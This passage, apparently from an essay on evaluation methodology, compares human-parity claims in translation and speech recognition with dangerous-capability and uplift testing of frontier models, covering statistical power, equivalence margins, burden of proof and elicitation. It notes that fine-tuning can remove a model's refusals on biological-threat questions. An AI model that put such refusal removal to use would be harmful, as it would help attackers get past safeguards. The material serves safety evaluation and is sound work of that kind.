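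The crowd workers, judging isolated sentences, favored the human translation once the test contained only real Chinese. But in the 2018 experiment by Läubli and colleagues, professionals judging isolated sentences of real Chinese leaned slightly toward the machine. The most likely explanation is that the human lead on single sentences is small enough that two translators making 189 choices between them could easily miss it.

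Easy material makes a gap harder to detect by lowering the average difference. If a translator leads by 5 points on half the sentences and has no lead on the other half, the average lead is 2.5 points, and a tester needs roughly four times as many ratings to detect it. Microsoft's three further samples did not help because it drew them all at random from the same mixed set, so each contained about the same share of translated English. Drawing more samples from an unrepresentative set only gives a more precise estimate of the average for that set.

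Safety test writers can simplify the material in much the same way. An examiner who turns a research problem into an exam question has already decided which facts matter and made sure that an answer exists. The planted route in the institute's earlier ranges similarly guaranteed attackers a way in. A model that has been told, or can infer, that a way in exists doesn't have to decide whether to keep looking, which is one of the hard parts of a real attack.

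### Speakers the machine had heard before

The speech test had a different flaw. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard portion also appear in the recordings that developers use to train their systems, some of them in as many as eight conversations. A neural network can memorize how a particular person talks. If this one did, its 5.8% error rate is lower than it would be for speakers who were not in the training recordings.

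Stolcke and Droppo checked by comparing the 36 familiar speakers with the other four. At first sight the criticism looked right, because the machine's error rate was 5.9% for familiar speakers and 7.5% for new ones. But the professional transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, had error rates of 6.0% and 7.7% on the same two groups. The four new speakers were simply harder to understand. Subtracting the human difference from the machine's leaves an estimate of how much the machine gained from familiarity:

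(7.5 − 5.9) − (7.7 − 6.0) = 1.6 − 1.7 = −0.1 percentage points

This comparison cleverly uses the human baseline as a control instead of a competitor, and it largely rules out the idea that memorized voices explain the machine's success. It cannot rule out a small benefit from memorized voices, because four speakers is a very small sample. The machine's lead over the transcribers on Switchboard was only 0.1 points, so a benefit too small to detect could have put the machine ahead.

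Saon and colleagues also worried about a slower kind of leakage. Researchers had been tuning their systems on the same test from 2000 for years, and might have fitted its quirks without ever training on it. IBM therefore also tested on four sets of telephone recordings that nobody had used for more than a decade. The progress was real, since improvements to one of IBM's models cut the error rate by 10% on Switchboard, from 8.0% to 7.2%, and by between 8% and 12% on each of the four old sets.

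The improved model still had error rates of 9.6% to 10.7% on the older sets, well above its 7.2% on Switchboard. IBM had no human transcripts of those recordings, so nobody knows whether people would have found them equally hard. Until someone measures that, a claim of parity on Switchboard is little evidence of parity on telephone calls in general.

CallHome consists of conversations between friends and relatives, whereas nearly all the training recordings were of strangers talking about an assigned topic, so CallHome tested machines on a style of speech that was rare in their training. IBM's system made 87% more errors on CallHome than on Switchboard, while the best of IBM's transcribers made 33% more, which suggests that people adapt much better to unfamiliar material. In Microsoft's human baseline, however, people made 92% more errors on CallHome, and by that comparison the machine has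 no disadvantage. The conclusion therefore depends on which transcribers are used to represent people.

### Who is missing from an average

An overall error rate also hides differences between speakers. Microsoft's system assumed that each end of a call had one speaker, so on CallHome it had error rates of 37.5% and 64.7% for two people who came on the line only briefly. They said so little that these errors barely affected the average of 11%.

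The effect is more serious when an entire group is missing or rare in the test material. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues ran commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. These figures describe the systems of that time, more than three years after the first parity claim. Suppose a machine has an error rate of 5% for the group that supplies nine-tenths of the speech in a test, and 10% for the group that supplies the rest. Its average is 5.5%, so it would seem at least as good as a transcriber with an error rate of 5.6% for everyone, even though it makes almost twice as many errors as the transcriber for the smaller group.

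In dangerous-capability tests, averages mislead in the opposite direction, by understating the danger. A speech recognizer has to serve whoever calls, but an attacker can choose the method the model helps with most. If a model is useless on nine ways of making a weapon and as good as a specialist on the tenth, its average score is far below expert level, but the tenth may be all the attacker needs. Testers should therefore report results separately for each method or subfield and compare the best result with the threshold. If there are few questions in each subfield, some of the highest scores will be due to luck, so testers should repeat the test with new questions where the model did best.

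### Leaked and saturated tests

A model that has seen test questions in training has an advantage like that of a speech recognizer trained on the same speakers it is tested on. Astra's 100% on OpenAI's benchmark of known software flaws could partly reflect such exposure. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI rebuilt the benchmark with flaws from the previous three months because the original no longer distinguished between strong models, and that Astra scored 39% on the new version.

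The missing 61 points may be the effect of leakage, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, just as the four new speakers were harder to understand. To separate the two explanations, a tester needs a baseline like Stolcke and Droppo's transcribers. Human experts who know neither set of flaws could attempt both, or so could an older model whose training ended before either set became public. If the experts succeed on 70% of the old flaws and 30% of the new ones, then difficulty accounts for about 40 of the 61 points. A perfect score on the old flaws complicates this subtraction, because the model might also have solved harder flaws of the same kind, which the test did not include.

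Leakage of test questions into training data makes a model look more capable than it is, so for a safety threshold the error is on the cautious side. But someone who would rather not tighten safeguards can always respond to a high score by suggesting that the questions leaked. OpenAI's tests on a hardened browser and operating system rule out that explanation, because no training data could have contained flaws that were still unknown.

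Saturation, when models solve nearly everything in a test, is a problem even if nothing has leaked. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe both problems with one formula for how well a question distinguishes between strong models:

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the difficulty of the question and c is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't help tell models apart. The last term, z, runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict. As models improve, c rises, and more questions become too easy to be informative. On a 100-question test where 90 questions are now trivial, scores of 93 and 97 look close even though one model solved 3 of the 10 informative questions and the other solved 7.

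The formula is an assumption about how tests behave rather than a finding, and Esposito and Zhang's data on what expert question-writers earn come from micro1, a company that supplies such experts. However, the AI Security Institute's experience fits the formula well. The institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, on each exercise. It says that without this limit, models succeed so often that it can no longer calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit keeps the scores comparable over time but makes them understate what the models can do.

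A saturated test is especially misleading in a comparison between a model and people. If specialists and the model both score 98%, the questions were too easy to separate them, and the specialists might still be far better at the problems that hold up a weapons program. A tester who wants to know whether the model can replace the specialists should include problems that some of them fail, and should try the questions on people before using them on the model.

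Harder questions are not always more representative, though, and difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for a model. When Irregular tested models' ability to attack real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the challenges labeled hard but only 30% of those labeled medium. A developer that sets its threshold at "solves the hard challenges" and assumes that models will solve the medium ones first may misjudge how much warning it has. Developers can avoid this assumption by choosing tasks based on what an attacker would need to do and labeling their difficulty only after people and models have tried them.

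## Why finding no difference does not show equality

After choosing the people, judges and material, a tester still needs a rule for turning scores into a verdict. Microsoft's translation team counted a tie as parity. But two translations can tie either because they are equally good or because the test was too small or noisy to detect a difference.

### Two definitions of parity

Hassan and colleagues first defined parity intuitively. A machine has reached it if a bilingual person judges its translation to be equivalent in quality to a human one. To apply this to a whole set of sentences, they adopted a second definition, on which their claim rests: parity means "no statistically significant difference" between the scores of the machine translations and those of the human translations.

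The first definition requires somebody to judge the translations equivalent, while the second requires only that nobody has found a difference. A significance test starts from the assumption that the translations are equally good. It rejects that assumption only if chance would rarely produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, which usually means less than 5% of the time. With few ratings, chance alone can produce large gaps, so hardly any gap is large enough to reject the assumption.

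Suppose a human translation is 5 points better on the 100-point scale, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 29 points. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) gives about that figure for the 2021 WMT contest. With 10 ratings of each translation, the test would miss the difference 93% of the time, and each miss would count as parity under the second definition. With 1,000 ratings of each, it would miss the difference about 3% of the time. A team that wanted to claim parity would therefore do best to collect as few ratings as possible. Microsoft's team collected thousands, even though a smaller study would have been more likely to meet its definition of parity.

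The team's own ratings show the effect. In the second and third of three rounds, Combo-6 scored 1.2 and 1.6 points higher than the Google output that people had corrected. Neither gap was statistically significant, so the two were at parity by the second definition. When the team pooled all three rounds, the gap was 1.7 points and significant, so they were no longer at parity by that definition.

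The critics noticed this problem but later made the same mistake. In a footnote to their 2018 paper, Läubli and colleagues warned that the word "parity" may lead readers to expect evidence of equivalence. Two years later, they described their own starting assumption, that judges prefer neither translation, as "implying human–machine parity".

### How small a difference a test can detect

A test's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Power rises with the size of the difference and the number of items, and falls as the ratings get noisier. By convention, researchers aim for at least 80%.

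Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2020), in *Statistical Power and Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, calculated the power of the test that the WMT contest uses. They expressed the difference between two translators as the chance that a translation by the first scores lower than one by the second, so 50% means no difference. These are some of their results:

| Translations rated | Power if the chance is 40% | Power if it is 45% | Power if it is 47% |
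|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 44% | 14% | 8% |
| 385 | 99.8% | 67% | 30% |
| 1,485 | about 100% | 99.7% | 81% |

With 55 items, the test would show a difference 8% of the time if there were a small one and 5% of the time if there were none, so a tie would give the tester almost no evidence about which is true.

The relevant sample size is the number of different translations, not the number of ratings. Microsoft reported at least 1,827 ratings for each entry, but Graham and colleagues found that these covered only 181 different sentences, 92 of them originally written in Chinese. They therefore repeated the comparison with crowd workers, using only articles first written in Chinese. The workers rated each article's sentences in their original order and then rated the article as a whole. On about 900 sentences per entry, the human translation averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 76.5, a significant difference.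 On about 110 whole articles per entry, they averaged 78.9 and 76.0, which was not a significant difference. By Microsoft's second definition, the same evaluation therefore refuted parity on sentences and confirmed it on whole articles. Graham and colleagues knew beforehand that the article test would be too weak and ran it as a demonstration.

They also found a tie between Combo-6 and the corrected Google output, at 76.5 and 76.6, and called this one legitimate because the sample was large enough. A large sample makes a tie more informative but still leaves some room for a difference. If these ratings varied as much as those in the 2021 contest, the true gap could plausibly be up to about 2.3 points in either direction. The tie is therefore good evidence that the two are within 3 points of each other, but not that they are within 1.

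Low statistical power casts much more doubt on a finding of no difference than on a finding of a difference. Graham and colleagues criticize Läubli and colleagues for using only 50 articles. But the judges in that study showed a statistically significant preference for the human translation when they read whole articles, and a test too weak to detect small differences can still detect a large one. The main danger is that the measured preference is larger than the true one, since only unusually large gaps reach significance in a small study.

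Wei and colleagues calculate the smallest difference an evaluation can reliably detect. They examined 4,004 comparisons that Microsoft had run over two years, with about 600 ratings per system. For Chinese to English, the comparisons could reliably detect gaps of 2.6 points or more, but the median gap between two systems was only 1.5 points. Hassan and colleagues had about 610 to 650 ratings per entry on each of their three further samples. The human translation's lead was below 2.6 points on all three, so a real lead of that size could easily have gone unnoticed. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many ratings, so no affordable test can detect every difference, and testers have to decide which differences are small enough to ignore.

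### Testing for equality

A confidence interval shows which differences are compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. A wide interval around zero means that the data are compatible with a large difference as well as with none. A narrow interval around zero means that any difference is small.

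An equivalence test compares the confidence interval for the difference with an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference considered too small to matter. The tester fixes the margin before the test and concludes that two things are equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies inside it. The interval is usually 90% because the tester runs two tests, one at each edge of the margin, and accepts a 5% risk of error in each. A non-inferiority test uses only one edge, because it checks whether the machine is worse than people by more than the margin, not whether it is better.

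The 2018 experiment with professional translators shows the difference between these tests. When the translators judged single sentences for adequacy, they preferred the human translation in 86 of 189 choices, leaving out ties. The share and its 90% interval are:

86 / 189 = 45.5%

45.5% ± 1.645 × √(0.455 × 0.545 / 189) = 39.5% to 51.5%

The interval includes 50%, so the translators showed no significant preference. Suppose the researchers had decided beforehand that any share between 45% and 55% would count as equal. The interval extends well below 45%, so the data do not show equivalence either, and the experiment did not settle the question.

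With 189 choices, the comparison could not have shown equivalence within 5 percentage points of an even split, whatever the translators had chosen, because the confidence interval extends about 6 points on each side. Even an exact tie would need at least 271 choices to show equivalence, and a researcher who wanted an 80% chance of showing it for two truly equal translations would need about 860. Researchers also have to set the margin before they see the data, because somebody who saw the interval first could pick a margin of 39% to 61% and claim equivalence.

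On the same 189 choices, the machine does pass a non-inferiority test. The upper end of the interval is 51.5%, below the 55% edge, so on isolated sentences the machine was not worse by more than the margin. This treats every choice as independent, but only two translators made them, so the true interval is probably wider. On whole articles, judges preferred the human translation in 104 of 178 choices, or 58.4%, with a 90% interval of 52.4% to 64.5%. The machine fails the non-inferiority test there, and the human lead is significant. A suitable statistical test cannot make up for material that hides errors, as the isolated sentences did here.

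### An uplift trial with forty people

Finding no difference has more serious consequences in a trial of whether a model helps novices. Suppose a developer recruits 40 novices and gives half of them the model. Without it, 5 of 20 (25%) succeed at a simulated task, and with it, 8 of 20 (40%) succeed. The uplift is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −14 to +44 points.

The difference is far from statistically significant, and a developer could truthfully report that the trial "found no significant uplift". But the best estimate is that the model raised the success rate by more than half, and the data are compatible with the success rate rising from 25% to almost 70%. If the true uplift were 15 percentage points, a trial of this size would miss it more than four times in five.

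A developer that wants to rule out dangerous uplift needs a non-inferiority test with the usual roles reversed. It has to show that people with the model do not do better by more than the margin, so the upper end of the interval decides the result. If the true uplift is zero, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / m²

Here p is the success rate in both groups and m is the margin. The value 1.645 limits to 5% the risk of wrongly ruling out an uplift as large as m, and 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of ruling out that uplift when the true uplift is zero. For a success rate of 25% and a margin of 10 points, the formula gives about 232 people per group. Halving the margin to 5 points raises this to more than 900. If a model gives a real but tolerable uplift of 5 points, ruling out a 10-point uplift also takes nearly 1,000 people per group.

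### Active Site's laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest public trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, attempting five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

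The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues say that the trial was underpowered. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. The tasks turned out to be much harder. They calculate that, at the success rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

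Yet whether the trial ruled out a large uplift depends on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, a standard method for small counts gives a 95% interval from about −10 to +7, so the trial rules out a 10-point rise under its own conditions. It does not rule out a doubling, because almost nobody succeeded and a doubling from 4% to 8% would add only 4 points. A developer could therefore report a rule-out finding if it had set its margin at 10 points, but not if it had set it at a doubling. The ratio is probably the safer scale for applying the result to real attacks. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, so success rates outside the trial are likely to be much lower, and a gap in points measured inside it would mean little there.

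Partial results suggest that the models gave some help. Among people with the models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, but that count overstates the evidence because a person who starts well is also more likely to reach the later steps. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated the effect on a typical task at a factor of about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to treat its result as a hypothesis for the next trial.

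Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* summarizes its results as no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks and a positive trend. A forum essay turned this into the title *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*. Many people will remember that title, although the essay's summary uses the more careful wording and its main argument is that help for experts matters more.

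Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's results before they came out. The median forecast was a 12% success rate without the models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest revision seems right, because the trial is evidence against the 15-point rise they had expected but is compatible with the models more than doubling a low success rate.

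The same survey suggests a way to set a margin. Parry and colleagues also asked people how they would estimate outbreak risk if a future trial found success rates of 5% without the models and 25% with them. The median estimate roughly doubled, to 0.7%. If a developer considers a doubling of that risk unacceptable, a 20-point margin is too wide. The forecasts are guesses, but they link the margin to a harm. Anthropic's threshold uses the phrase "significantly help", which leaves whoever reads the results to make that link.

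### Acting without a verdict

Developers have sometimes strengthened safeguards before establishing that a model needed them. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its next level of protections, ASL-3, which included tighter security for the model itself and filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required these protections. Its policy at the time demanded them for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

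Part of the evidence was an uplift trial that tested written plans. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. None of the six other developers the institute reviewed had such a trial. *Claude 4*, a summary of the model's technical documentation, gives scores of 25% ± 13% for the internet-only group and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4. That is an uplift of 2.53 times, and Anthropic had set the maximum acceptable uplift at 2.8 times.

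A developer that looked only at the best estimate, 2.53, would have concluded that the model was under the limit of 2.8. But if the ±13% is a 95% interval, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4, so the trial could not show that it was below the limit. Anthropic judged 2.53 too close to the limit and applied the safeguards. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan said that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but that in unclear cases "we want to bias towards caution".

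OpenAI faced the same uncertainty over Astra in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It concluded 25 days later that Astra had reached that level.

Acting early delayed work and used computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the announcement, reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. The company had extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% of the computing power it covered. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, Astra would have spent those 25 days under controls designed for a weaker model. But the statement would have been easier to check if OpenAI had also said what result would have let it rule the level out.

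### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof determines what happens after an inconclusive test. If critics have to show that a model has reached a threshold, the developer need not act, but if the developer has to show that the model has not reached it, the developer must apply safeguards.

Incentives are a strong reason to put the burden of proof on developers. A developer decides how many people to recruit, how long they work and how much to spend. If an inconclusive result is enough to clear the model, the cheapest and noisiest trial is the most likely to clear it. The invented trial with 20 people per group would do so. If the developer has to rule the danger out, it benefits from running a larger and more precise trial. Outsiders usually can't run the trial themselves, because they don't have access to the model before release or to a version without safeguards.

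Costs are the other reason. Let p be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, L the loss from leaving off safeguards that it needs, and C the cost of adding safeguards that it does not need. Adding them is the better choice when the expected loss is larger than the expected cost:

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which means p > C / (C + L)

If missing a real danger would do 99 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1%. If the two harms are equal, it should act only above 50%. A developer should therefore adopt a light safeguard at a lower probability than a measure as disruptive as halting all training. OpenAI followed this logic to some extent when it paused only the work that did not meet the new requirements.

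The formula also shows that "cannot rule out" is too vague to decide every case, because it fits a probability of 2% as well as 60%. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers' cybersecurity thresholds and found mostly phrases such as "material uplift" and "meaningful uplift". One exception is the company Magic, whose policy refers to cutting the cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the evidence is uncertain. They recommend combining test results and expert judgment in a network of linked probabilities, so that a developer can state how likely the danger is. Many of those probabilities would be guesses, but outsiders could see and debate them.

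One objection is that nobody can prove a negative, so a rule like this would trigger the strongest safeguards for every model. Developers would then pay for protections that most models do not need, and users would face more refusals, especially biologists asking ordinary scientific questions.

Ruling out an uplift larger than a stated margin is much easier than proving that there is none. A weak model may not need a trial, because it is enough to show that the model fails at one essential step that its users cannot do themselves. Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, did not need the ASL-3 protections. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, as High, not Critical. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not those for novel weapons or AI research. Those negative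 findings relied heavily on judgment, and some may be wrong, but they show that developers who accept some burden of proof do not trigger every safeguard for every model.

The objection is stronger for the best models. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by one of the people who ran the Active Site trial, says that developers could once rule out biological risks because models did worse than experts on written tests. Models now beat the experts on most of those tests, so ruling out the risks requires a trial with people. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. A trial large enough to rule out a rise from 25% to 35% would need about three times as many participants, although METR notes that most of the cost is fixed.

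If the best models trigger safeguards because nobody has done the work to clear them, the rule is working as intended. Nobody knows whether those models are safe without the safeguards, and the developer can pay to find out. METR's proposal makes this more practical. Developers would run large trials about twice a year, use the results to check their faster tests, and rely on those tests for models released in between. They would also build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the filters take months to develop and early use helps reduce wrongful refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that testers plan a few interim checks and correct for them, so that they can stop as soon as the answer is clear. In translation tests, this saved 18% of the ratings without losing statistical power. Stopping at an unplanned point because the results look good would make false findings more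 likely.

The developer still needs a reason to finish the investigation. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections if further tests cleared Opus 4, and OpenAI reached a firm finding on Astra within a month. A provisional safeguard should come with a date for the next test and the margin the result must meet for the safeguard to end. Otherwise, the safeguard may become permanent without anyone showing that it is needed, or the developer may find it easier to raise the threshold than to gather the evidence.

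Developers that publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run need the evidence before release, because they cannot add filters to copies people have already downloaded. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can add filters if a later trial shows a large uplift, and METR argues that a few months of extra risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely.

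## Errors that make a model look too weak

The researchers who claimed human parity stood to gain from high scores, so Microsoft's speech team had good reason to keep adding neural networks until its system beat the transcribers. A developer testing a model for dangerous abilities may gain from a low score, because a high one means paying for stronger safeguards or delaying the release. The developer therefore has less reason to keep working until the model does its best.

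How far the developer's interest departs from everyone else's depends on who bears the harm. If the developer bears only a share s of the loss L from missing safeguards, and considers only its own interest, the rule for weighing that loss against the cost C of needless ones becomes

p > C / (C + s × L)

Suppose the loss L is 99 times the cost of safeguards C. Someone who counts the whole loss (s = 1) would adopt the safeguards at any probability above 1%, but a developer that bears a tenth of it (s = 0.1) would wait until the probability reached about 9%. If the safeguards cost ten times as much, these thresholds rise to about 9% and 50%. Lawsuits, a damaged reputation and employees who care about the outcome all increase the developer's s.

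Bias can also be unintentional, because people look harder for mistakes in results they dislike. A developer may check whether leaked questions inflated an alarming score, but accept a reassuring score from a model that kept running out of time. Anthropic did something similar when it questioned only the employees whose survey answers suggested danger.

### Corrections that would delay safeguards

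The critics of the parity claims were correcting readings that were too high, and most of what they changed lowered the machine's standing relative to people. A developer that copied them exactly would usually make its threshold harder to reach:

| Correction | Effect on a parity claim | Effect on a safety trigger if copied exactly | What a safety tester should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful or more skilled people as the baseline | The machine has to match better work | Safeguards wait until the model matches better people | Use the people the threshold describes |
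| Expert judges | They notice errors that non-experts miss | Safeguards usually come later, because the model loses marks for subtle errors | Keep the correction |
| Whole articles instead of single sentences | Inconsistencies between sentences count against the machine | Safeguards wait until the model can complete a whole project | Test whole projects if the model works alone, and single steps too if it works with people |
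| Only text first written in Chinese | The machine loses the easier half of the test | Safeguards wait until the model succeeds on harder material | Use the tasks an attacker would choose, however easy or hard |
| Proof that any gap is small | A noisy tie no longer counts as parity | Safeguards wait until somebody proves that the model equals people | Make the developer prove that the model falls short |

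Expert judges make the result more accurate in both settings, because they notice rare insights as well as subtle errors.

Representative material makes tests of both translation and dangerous capabilities more accurate, as long as testers choose it because it is representative and not because it is hard. Toral and colleagues separated out the test sentences originally written in English because Microsoft's claim was about Chinese news, and the test happened to get harder as a result. An attacker can pick the easiest target worth attacking, so a cybersecurity test made up of the hardest targets would mostly record failures at attacks that nobody needs to attempt.

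The human baseline has to match the threat. Suppose a model's score on a biology test rises by one point a month, ordinary professionals score 60, and hand-picked specialists with plenty of time score 72. If a developer adds safeguards when the model matches the baseline, switching from the professionals to the specialists delays them by a year. That is reasonable if the threshold concerns whether the model can replace those specialists. If it concerns whether the model can help novices, neither group's score is the right comparison, and the delay is unjustified.

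Whether to test a model on whole projects or single steps also depends on the threat, since a skilled person can do the steps that the model gets wrong. Jackson and colleagues found that developers' thresholds often don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert. They add that tests often underestimate what determined attackers could do by combining a model's output with tools they already have.

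### Getting a model's best performance

Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing power a tester uses to get a model's best performance. Critics of the parity claims rarely had to consider it, because Microsoft's engineers had already tuned the systems. A safety tester can give a model a web browser or a place to run code, write better instructions, train it further on similar tasks, or let it try several times or work for longer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits these choices is only a claim about one test configuration.

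The AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates each model's time horizon in cybersecurity, here the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget for each task from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased this estimate for the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that the estimate doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. The increase from 2 hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings, so at that rate a tester who kept to the smaller budget would first report a 14-hour time horizon about 13 months later than one who used the larger budget.

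A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that a task a person could finish in a minute takes a model thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. No model completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

Larger token budgets are fairly cheap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. A tester could therefore run 71 exercises five times each for about $3,550, compared with $1.9 million for Active Site's laboratory trial. AISI also describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. In AISI's data, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In this example, each doubling would add 5.4 points, so the model would succeed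 about 17.5% of the time with 10 million tokens. A developer that requires safeguards at a 20% success rate would clear the model if it tested with 10 million tokens but add safeguards if it tested with 50 million.

The effect varies greatly between subjects. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual and let them submit many answers to the same problem. The gains below are averages in percentage points, and the two columns overlap, so they cannot be added together:

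| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
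| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose little because its usual budget was already large. HealthBench scores also rose little, even with more than 600 times the usual budget, so length of work did not limit the models there. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the sample had only twelve problems, and 11.7 points equals between one and two problems.

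These scores also count a problem as solved if any submitted answer was right, even if the model later abandoned that answer. This scoring suits tasks where the user can tell which answer works. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model was told after each one whether it was correct, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit works, but a novice whose cell culture fails may not find out for days and may still not know what went wrong. The lower figure is therefore probably the better guide to biology.

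Further training can affect a model's score even more than budget does, or hardly at all. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to use a web browser for biology questions. On one set of long-answer questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human experts. A tester who accepted the zero would have learned nothing about the model's knowledge, because the score reflected only refusals, which an attacker can train away.

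The same approach barely worked in cybersecurity. The model had never refused those tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Three further methods, including having it choose the best of several next steps, added at most four points. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as giving up too soon or waiting on slow commands. Extra elicitation can reveal a hidden ability but cannot always supply one that the model lacks.

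Testers can also get very different scores from the same model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay from June 2025, points out that Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.6 a score of 0.21 on some research engineering problems where METR had given it 0.51. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable with METR's. That may be true, but a reader still can't tell from 0.24 how capable Sonnet 3.7 was.

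The essay gives two more examples of tests that understated what a model could do. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts. On one set of cybersecurity tests, other researchers raised a Meta model's success rate from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. The mistake did no harm because the Meta model was not dangerous, but the same mistake could have cleared a model that was.

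### How much effort is enough

A larger budget does not always improve a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that two models gained almost nothing in cybersecurity when their budget rose from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million. That is only one doubling, compared with more than four in AISI's work, so it does not rule out gains at much larger budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on a test of defensive security work, at a lower cost than some lower-scoring runs.

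Testers can find out where the gains stop without paying for a separate run at every budget. They run the model with the largest budget, record when it first solves each task, and calculate what the score would have been with less:

S(t) = runs that succeeded within t tokens / all runs

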